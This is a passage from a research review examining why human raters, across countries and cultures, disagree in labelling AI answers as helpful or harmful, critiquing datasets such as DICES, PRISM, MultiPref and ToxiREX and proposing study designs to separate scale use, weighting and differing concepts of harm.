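In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural zone helped to predict their ratings even after the researchers controlled for demographics. The effect was small: on average, knowing the zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 5.1%. The largest reduction, 18.4%, came from a dataset of AI-generated images in which people from each culture rated a different set of images, so part of it may reflect differences between the images. Without that dataset, the average reduction was 3.2%. The reduction for PRISM was 1.4%.

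Cultural zone explained only 0.4% of the variation between raters in CREHate, although Singapore and South Africa disagreed on a quarter of the posts. The figure may be so low because this measure mainly captures whether some zones are stricter overall, and two countries could object to the same number of posts but to different ones.

Saakyan and colleagues therefore also counted "culturally sensitive" items, which a majority in exactly one of four groups of countries would probably call unsafe. They grouped the countries by their positions on the two value scales. One such item was a comment asking how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would take to "wise up". All five raters from countries with traditional, self-expression values found it offensive, and none of the eight from countries with secular, self-expression values did. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were culturally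 sensitive by this test.

That figure may be too high, because a group of countries could count with only three raters. If opinion on an item were evenly split within each of two groups, and five people from each group rated it, the researchers' rule would label about 30% of such items culturally sensitive by chance. D3CODE contains many comments that divide people, so chance could produce a good share of its 485 sensitive items. With a stricter threshold, the overall rate fell to about 3%. Shuffling the raters' countries and recounting would show how many sensitive items to expect by chance.

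The method is also vulnerable to differences in how people use rating scales. For most datasets with graded scores, it treats any rating above the lowest option as "unsafe". A group that rarely chooses the lowest option would appear to notice dangers that other groups miss.

### Choices between AI answers

Ratings of offensive posts may be a poor guide to what people want from a chatbot. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and professional translators translated the requests and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

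Each participant saw 20 requests and chose the best of four answers to each. Most requests tested one of the two value scales from the World Values Survey. For these, two answers leaned towards opposite ends of the scale, a third was balanced, and the fourth was an AI model's ordinary reply. For example, someone who asked for help with a loss might want an answer that draws on their faith or one that doesn't mention religion.

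The two scales explained little of the difference between countries. In every country, the average person was close to the middle, and many people leaned clearly towards one end or the other. This is better evidence than PRISM's that country matters less than the individual, because everyone in the survey saw the same requests and nobody had to understand English. People also picked an answer instead of rating it, so a tendency to give high scores couldn't affect the result.

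But some of the variation within countries may be noise. Each person's position on a scale was the average of their choices, with 0 for one end, 0.5 for the balanced answer and 1 for the other end. If the requests were split evenly between the two scales, a typical participant made at most about seven choices on each. About a quarter of people who chose at random would then score below 0.35 or above 0.65 and seem to have a definite leaning. Asking the same people again would show how many of these leanings are real.

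Zhang, Milli and colleagues also found a reason why other projects might underestimate differences in values. They had 21 AI models answer the same 60 requests, and in 60–80% of cases a set of four answers from a model included none with traditional values, or none with survival values. People can't show that their values differ if all the answers they choose from have the same slant. PRISM used ordinary model answers, so this may be one reason the differences between countries in its data were small.

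To avoid this, the researchers instructed a model to write four answers that represent diverse values. They used this method to build *Community Alignment*, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English, and 2,582 of the prompts have at least ten raters each.

OpenAI ran a similar but smaller survey to check its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. An AI model also ranked the answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content,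 sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

The 80% measures how often participants agreed with the model's rankings, not agreement between people or between countries. If it refers to pairs of answers, and participants departed from the model's rankings independently, two participants would agree on about 68% of pairs. OpenAI says that the disagreements reveal "cultural divides" but doesn't say how large they are.

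### Three explanations of a gap between countries

When raters in one country give an answer a much higher harm score than raters in another, the two groups may use the rating scale differently, weigh the same harms differently, or have different concepts of harm.

Researchers who compare surveys across countries know the first problem well. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) describes two simple checks for it, using each person's average rating and how often they chose the ends of the scale. Its researchers then rescaled the ratings by subtracting each person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Any remaining difference is in which items people rated higher than others, not in how high they rated everything. Rescaling ratings of harm this way would also erase a real difference in strictness, because people in a country who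 truly find everything more offensive would end up with scores that look the same as everyone else's.

D3CODE's raters in Arab countries had both the highest average score and the largest spread. This is only weak evidence that they had a habit of choosing extreme numbers, because most scores were near the bottom of the scale, where a higher average tends to come with a larger spread.

People in different countries may also understand a question differently. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) reanalysed a survey on trust in scientists from 68 countries and regions. It found that the answers were only partly comparable, and that some countries' rankings depended on the scoring method. Nobody seems to have done the same analysis for "helpful" or "harmful".

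Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a test called differential item functioning. It could be used to compare raters from different countries who are equally strict overall and find the answers they still score differently. This would show where the countries diverge, but not why. People might score an insult to someone's parents differently because they value family honour differently, or because their word for "harmful" doesn't cover insults at all. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviews in which raters explain how they understand the criteria.

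Using English everywhere doesn't solve this problem. A rater in Egypt may understand "offensive" through the nearest Arabic word. Raters with weak English could also guess, which is hard to detect. In D3CODE, raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. Native speakers probably didn't understand less, but perhaps they were more willing to admit confusion. English speakers who do paid online work may also be more like Americans than their neighbours are, in which case these studies underestimate the differences between countries.

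*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to OpenAI's survey, comes closest to measuring weights directly. After ranking the answers, participants scored specific criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). For one prompt, from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued, the criteria included stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone. If people in two countries agreed that an answer was neutral but gave neutrality different scores, they would differ in how they weighted it.

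Hitzig and colleagues combined these scores into a rating for each answer and tested it on new answers. Returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries both preferred the higher-rated of two answers a little over 60% of the time. The returning participants' priorities thus seem to predict the choices of a more international group about as well as their own, which is some evidence that those priorities don't differ greatly between countries. But 60% isn't far above chance, so the ratings could be missing large differences.

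### A design that could separate them

No published study seems to have all the features needed to distinguish the three explanations. In the best design, raters in several countries would score the same answers and also choose between pairs of them. Researchers would randomly assign bilingual raters to work in one language or the other. Raters would also judge particular effects separately, for example whether embarrassing someone in front of their family is a kind of harm at all, and how serious it is.

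| | Different scale use | Different weights | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers is more harmful? | The countries agree. | They differ when each answer is worse in some respect. | They differ when an effect counts as harm in only one country. |
| Bilingual raters working in either language | Their choices stay the same. | Their choices stay the same. | Their choices change with the word. |
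| Is this effect a harm at all? | Both countries say yes. | Both say yes, but one thinks it minor. | One country says no. |

The results could still be ambiguous. If people in one country give family embarrassment no weight at all, their ratings will look like those of people whose concept of harm excludes it. And bilingual people may use the same concept in both languages, so finding no effect of language among them wouldn't prove that people who speak only one of the languages share that concept.

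Even a clear result would not settle whether "helpful" and "harmful" are thick concepts, because countries could differ in the same ways over descriptive words, as Väyrynen's examples of "painful" and "spicy" suggest. Languages also draw different distinctions where no values are involved. Russian, for example, has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue.

This design would therefore also need to compare ratings for descriptive words such as "complicated". If two countries differed only over "harmful", evaluation would be a more plausible cause. If countries hardly differed over "harmful", that wouldn't count against its being a thick concept, because people in all of them might share the concept, and Williams didn't claim that every thick concept belongs to only one society.

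## Reasons given for the disagreements

Comparisons between groups and countries can show who disagrees with whom, but not why, because labels don't include the raters' reasons. Some researchers have read disputed answers and tried to work out what divided the raters, and others have studied the reasons the raters themselves gave.

### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen disputed pairs of answers from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes: unclear tasks, style, refusals and errors.

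| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Each answer fits a valid reading of the request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and another shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A comparison of two cities' hot pots, arranged by feature or by city | 20% | 32% |
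| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | How to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | One model attempts a garbled sum and another says it can't | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, one refuses | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
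| Refusals | Both answers refuse | Two ways of challenging a question about why Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken answers | Two wrong algorithms for the same mathematical problem | 14% | 24% |

A disputed pair could have several causes. The percentages add up to 161% for MultiPref and 162% for HelpSteer2, so the average pair had about 1.6 causes. The refusal rows probably overlap, because two of them describe why a model refused and the other two describe which kinds of answer the raters were comparing. In the pet example, one model declined for the animal's sake and the other complied, so the pair seems to fit both "safety" and "one answer complies, one refuses".

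With samples this small, the 38% for length in MultiPref could easily be off by nearly ten points, so its difference from the 44% in HelpSteer2 may be due to chance. The gap in safety refusals is more reliable. It probably reflects the choice of requests, since MultiPref includes some from the half of Anthropic's 2022 dataset in which people tried to provoke harmful replies.

The researchers assigned these causes without asking the raters. To check the categories, three of them sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The kappas were higher than in *Consistency is Key*, where two researchers doing a similar task scored below 0.5. Even so, the three researchers often disagreed about why the raters had disagreed,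 although they had all worked on the list of causes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than raters' errors, and that things like length, complexity and unclear requests influence over 75% of them. But an unclear request isn't a predilection. More importantly, by "errors" they mean mistakes in the AI's answers, and none of their ten categories covers a rater who misread an answer or clicked the wrong button. If raters had disagreed because one of them was careless, a researcher who read the pair afterwards would still notice that one answer was longer. It would be useful to sort pairs on which raters *agreed* as well. If those answers differed in length just as often, length would be a less convincing explanation of the disagreements.

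### Liking an answer and finding it helpful

Disagreements over unclear tasks are the easiest to match with one of the three explanations, underspecification. Someone who asks a chatbot to pretend to be a database server may want a character or a simulation, and one more sentence from the user would settle which. Disagreements over complexity often look similar, because users rarely state their level of education. But the person who asked about Schrödinger's cat said they had overheard the term and weren't sure they knew what it was. Both raters had reason to picture a beginner, and may have disagreed about how much physics a beginner can use.

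Zhang and colleagues point out that errors in the answers could divide raters in two ways. A rater may miss a mistake through lack of knowledge or attention, or two raters may both spot it but disagree about how much it matters. In the mathematical example, both models named a well-known algorithm that doesn't solve the problem by itself. A rater who knew this still had to choose one of the answers, perhaps by deciding which was less misleading.

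Length is the hardest cause to classify. If a rater prefers the 53-word answer about necklaces, she may like short answers as a matter of taste, in which case she isn't disagreeing with anyone about what is helpful. She may be picturing a shopper at the counter, which would be underspecification. Or she may think that a long list of considerations makes a small decision harder for anybody. Only in this last case would her dispute with a rater who values thoroughness be an example of contested content.

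The two projects asked raters different questions, which allows a weak test of whether length affects judgments of helpfulness or only how much people like an answer. MultiPref's raters said which answer they preferred, so they could legitimately choose by personal taste. HelpSteer2's raters scored helpfulness, and had a separate scale for verbosity. If length affected only how much people liked an answer, it should have caused fewer of the disputes in HelpSteer2, but it came up about as often there. Raters may think that length affects helpfulness, or they may just report how much they like an answer when asked how helpful it is.

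Asking raters whether someone who chose the other answer made a mistake could separate differences in taste from disagreements about what serves users. A rater who merely prefers brevity would presumably say no, while one who thought the long answer served users badly might say yes. Even then, the two raters might differ only in how they weigh brevity against completeness, and people can disagree in that way about "painful" as well.

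### A dispute about disciplining a pet

In one MultiPref example, a user asked for "acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet". One answer was that physical discipline isn't an acceptable way to train or correct a pet, and the other gave some acceptable ways. The raters disagreed about which was better.

The raters could have disagreed about a fact, such as whether smacking a dog makes it more aggressive. They could have read the request differently, since "physically discipline" might mean hitting a dog or just holding it by the collar. Or they could have agreed on both points but disagreed about whether an animal's pain is relevant. The DICES questions about harmful content explicitly include harm to animals, but a rater without such an instruction might think only about the user.

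The raters might also have agreed that the second answer put the animal at some risk and that the first didn't give the user what they wanted, but disagreed about which was worse. A rater could also have found the first answer more *helpful* because it corrected a false assumption in the question.

MultiPref's separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness could narrow down why the raters disagreed. If all four called the refusal more harmless and the list more helpful, and disagreed only about which they preferred, they would be weighing the two qualities differently. If they disagreed about which was more harmless, the cause must be a disagreement about the facts, the request or what counts as harm, or a rater's mistake, and the labels wouldn't show which.

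Refusals may cause few disputes, but some of the sharpest ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict which requests would produce answers that divide raters, and applied it to WildBench, a test set of real users' requests. Of the 50 requests predicted to divide raters most, 42% involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 16% involved an unclear task. In the two preference datasets, the choice between complying and refusing accounted for only 4–5% of disputes. However, the WildBench figures rest on the model's predictions, which nobody checked by having people rate those answers.

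### What raters wrote about images

*Just a strange pic* examines comments from the 637 people who scored AI-generated images for DIVE. The prompts and images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of attempts to make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Raters could add a comment to any score, and they left 5,372.

Some comments suggest that raters disagreed about what a picture showed. One rater wrote of some red paint, "Scary without knowing it is paint. Most would assume blood". A rater who saw paint and one who saw blood could give the image different scores without disagreeing about what is harmful.

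Other comments concern what the raters were supposed to judge. The instructions told them to focus on the image, but many also judged the prompt. "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is," one wrote. This rater judged the two separately, but one who let a racist prompt raise the harm score of an innocent image would make the same mistake each time. Oesterling and colleagues describe a similar problem with raters who judge a user's request along with the chatbot's reply.

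The comments also suggest that raters disagree about what counts as harm. One rater called a picture of emaciated people "more sad than harmful". Raters mentioned fear 233 times. Nearly half of these mentions were about violent images, but the second-largest share was about images that raters had not considered harmful. Two people could therefore find a picture equally frightening but disagree about whether fright is a kind of harm. They would be disagreeing about what the word "harmful" covers, as in Väyrynen's example of whether it includes mere offence. But these comments are about different pictures, so they don't show two raters having this dispute.

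Raters also seemed to rank harms, often giving nudity more weight than stereotypes or violence. If other raters ranked them the other way, this looks like a difference in weighting. However, the researchers suggest that nudity is easier to recognize. Some raters who mentioned only nudity may not have noticed the stereotype.

The researchers measured moral language by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the comments for six moral concerns. It found at least one in 24.4% of them. Raters agreed slightly less about images when comments expressed concern for care (protecting others) or purity (avoiding what is disgusting or degrading). The purity result is weak evidence of a link between disagreement and values, because the model labelled purity poorly. When the researchers tested it on Reddit posts that trained people had labelled, only 31% of its purity labels were correct, and it found only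 20% of the posts that should have had one. It did better on care, with 75% of its labels correct, but still missed more than half of the relevant posts.

The comments also come from an uneven sample of the raters. A third of the raters left none, while 90 people (14%) left more than 20 each and together wrote at least 35% of the comments. The researchers began by reading comments on the images that had attracted the most, and those images may have been unusually provocative or strange.

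### Experts' reasons and the crowd's

In DICES, each "yes" to one of the 16 safety questions is also a reason for calling the conversation unsafe. In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) used a statistic similar to kappa to measure how well the crowd's reasons agreed with those of the trust and safety experts. The experts' labels differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations.

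| Reason for calling a conversation unsafe | Agreement between crowd and experts |
|---|---|
| Political affiliation | 0.40 |
| Harmful content | 0.31 |
| Unfair bias | 0.24 |
| Misinformation | 0.22 |
| Company policy | 0.13 |
| Any of these (the overall label) | 0.20 |

The groups agreed more on four of the five reasons than on whether a conversation was unsafe overall. We would expect this if "unsafe" is a broad verdict and the reasons have more descriptive content. But the overall label also includes mistakes from all 16 questions, and the agreement figures depend on how common each reason was, so this is only weak evidence for that view.

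Experts were much more concerned about bias than crowd raters were. They cited bias based on inherited attributes, such as race, for 24.6% of conversations, compared with an average of 11.6% among crowd raters. For bias related to gender or sexuality, the figures were 11.5% and 2.8%. Crowd raters more often objected to harmful advice and to the chatbot going along with abuse directed at itself.

In one conversation, a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny", and the chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask and asked why the user wanted to know. An expert called this unsafe because of bias, but 70 of the 104 crowd raters called it safe. They were supposed to judge the chatbot's last reply, which contained nothing insulting. The expert may have thought that a chatbot shows bias if it doesn't challenge an insulting question, in which case the two sides disagreed about what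 "bias" covers. Or the expert may have judged the whole exchange, which would mean the two sides understood the task differently.

The low agreement on company policy has a simpler explanation. Experts and the crowd cited policy about equally often, but for different conversations. *A Case for Moving Beyond "Gold Data" in AI Safety Evaluation* (2024), by the same researchers, suggests that the crowd is probably less familiar with policies that the experts helped to write. For example, when a user looked forward to setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July, the chatbot told them to "have a blast". An expert marked this unsafe because it discussed regulated goods, but an ordinary American might see nothing wrong with it, especially in a state where fireworks are legal. The disagreement might have disappeared if the crowd had known the rule, so this looks like underspecification.

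Wang, Díaz and colleagues also asked whether the crowd consistently disagreed with the experts about sexist conversations, where agreement was only 0.08. They found that the share of raters who answered "unsafe" varied relatively little between these conversations, and concluded that neither ambiguity nor random noise explained the low agreement. But firm opinions and guessing could both produce such a narrow range, because averaging over 104 people hides noise. If raters guessed, each with a 40% chance of answering "unsafe", the share would still fall between about 30% and 50% for nearly all the conversations.

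The form also records only one side's reasons in a dispute, because a rater who answers "no" throughout doesn't say why. She may have seen no danger, or seen one and thought it too small to matter. Oesterling and colleagues build a similar asymmetry into their models of raters, arguing that it is easier to list what makes a text unsafe than everything that makes it safe. That is reasonable for predicting labels, but understanding a dispute also requires the reasons of the rater who answered "no".

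### Disputes that raters classified themselves

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had raters sort their own disagreements about Reddit comments in six languages. Three raters read each comment in its thread. Those who thought it had a toxic implication wrote down the implication and answered questions about it, including whom it was about and whether it described something negative.

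The researchers then chose 47 English comments on which all three raters had agreed about the basic questions, such as whether the comment was toxic. The raters reviewed their answers to eight of the more detailed questions, this time seeing each other's answers, and classified each difference.

| Class | What it means | Share of comments, depending on the question |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | All three raters gave the same answer | 34–82% |
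| Error | Someone made a mistake | 2–21% |
| Orthogonal | The answers differ but are all correct | 0–34% |
| Subjective | The raters disagree but accept each other's readings as valid | 0–19% |
| Disjunct | None of the above, usually because a rater rejects another's reading | 0–9% |

These ranges exclude comments with mixed causes and differences that followed from an earlier answer. For every question, at least 72% of comments involved no real disagreement once the raters had corrected errors and set aside orthogonal differences.

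"Orthogonal" differences don't fit any of the three explanations. In one comment, a Reddit user described police violence at a protest in Belgium. One rater summarized it as saying that the police behaved badly compared with the protesters, and the others left out the comparison. None of the raters was wrong or thought the others were. Something similar may happen when raters choose between two AI answers. One rater might choose an answer because it is thorough, another might choose the other because it is quick to read, and each might agree with the other's description. Their choices would still count as a disagreement in the dataset, because each rater had to choose one answer.

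The subjective differences were mostly about interpretation. For example, one rater thought a comment was about far-right supporters of Donald Trump, while another thought it was about the whole Republican Party. People with identical values could disagree about this.

ToxiREX is less informative about disputes over harm, because it analyzed only comments that all three raters considered toxic. This excluded disputes about whether a comment was toxic, which were frequent, with a kappa of 0.35 for the English comments. The 47 comments are also a small sample, and the English raters were experts who settled some classifications by discussion. People who have to discuss each other's work may be generous in accepting a colleague's reading as valid.

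### Facts, weights and what the word covers

Reasons are more informative when researchers compare them with labels. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of whether a text or picture supports a statement, sorts pairs of judgments into four patterns, according to whether the labels match and whether the reasons match. In one example, both judgments depended on whether anyone could tell that a scene was in Colorado, but one label was "neutral" and the other was "contradiction". Both judgments came from a single rater, who judged a text and then a picture. The paper mentions similar cases involving different raters, and suggests that the boundaries between labels are partly subjective.

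Two raters of the plan for a five-day water fast could show the same pattern. Both might write that the plan could hurt someone with an eating disorder, yet only one might mark it harmful. Since they gave the same reason, they probably wouldn't be disagreeing about that risk. They might still disagree about how likely an injury must be for the plan to count as harmful, how to weigh the risk against an adult's freedom to choose, or whether giving someone a plan counts as harming them. But the pattern also occurs with "neutral" and "contradiction", which aren't thick concepts, so it isn't specific to evaluative words.

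Raters can also agree for different reasons, as DICES raters do when one objects to misinformation and another to bias. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), a small study of models that predict raters' labels and explanations, points out that identical labels don't imply identical reasoning. The two DICES raters might disagree about a conversation that had only one of these problems.

The reasons researchers have collected suggest that disputes about helpfulness and harm often have different sources. Disputes about helpfulness seem to come mostly from taste, unclear requests and how raters weigh qualities such as brevity. Disputes about harm also involve differences in weighting, but raters disagree too about what an image shows, which rules apply, and whether fright, an animal's pain or a failure to object counts as harmful. This last kind of disagreement is the most relevant to thick concepts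 because it concerns the content of "harmful" itself. It also has the least direct evidence, since these studies mostly leave the researcher to infer what a rater thinks the word covers.

A better study would show each rater the other's reason and ask whether it is true, whether it matters, and whether it describes a harm. A rater who replied "true, but it hardly matters" would be disagreeing about how much weight the reason deserves, while one who replied "true, and it's bad, but it isn't harm" would be disagreeing about what the word "harm" covers.

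### Whether stated reasons can be trusted

The raters' replies would be useful only if accurate. People often can't report how they reached a decision, and Oesterling and colleagues warn that the explanations AI raters give for their labels may be no more reliable.

How reliable the reasons are depends on when and how they are given. A rater who comments on a frightening image while looking at it has less time to invent a justification than one who explains an old label. The checklist in DICES puts reasons before the overall label, but a rater with a vague sense that something is wrong can tick whichever box seems closest. ToxiREX's raters explained their differences only after seeing others' answers, so some may have been persuaded. When researchers supply the reasons, as in "Diverging Preferences", they may find a plausible cause that played no part in the raters' choices.

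Researchers can test a stated reason by changing the answer and asking the rater again. Oesterling and colleagues did something similar with AI raters, editing texts and checking whether their models predicted the effect on the raters' labels. Suppose a human rater objects to the list of ways to discipline a pet because it might encourage hitting. If researchers rewrote the list to include only holding the animal's collar and she still objected, the risk of encouraging hitting couldn't have been her only reason. Length is harder to test this way, because cutting a 356-word answer to 53 words usually removes some of the advice.
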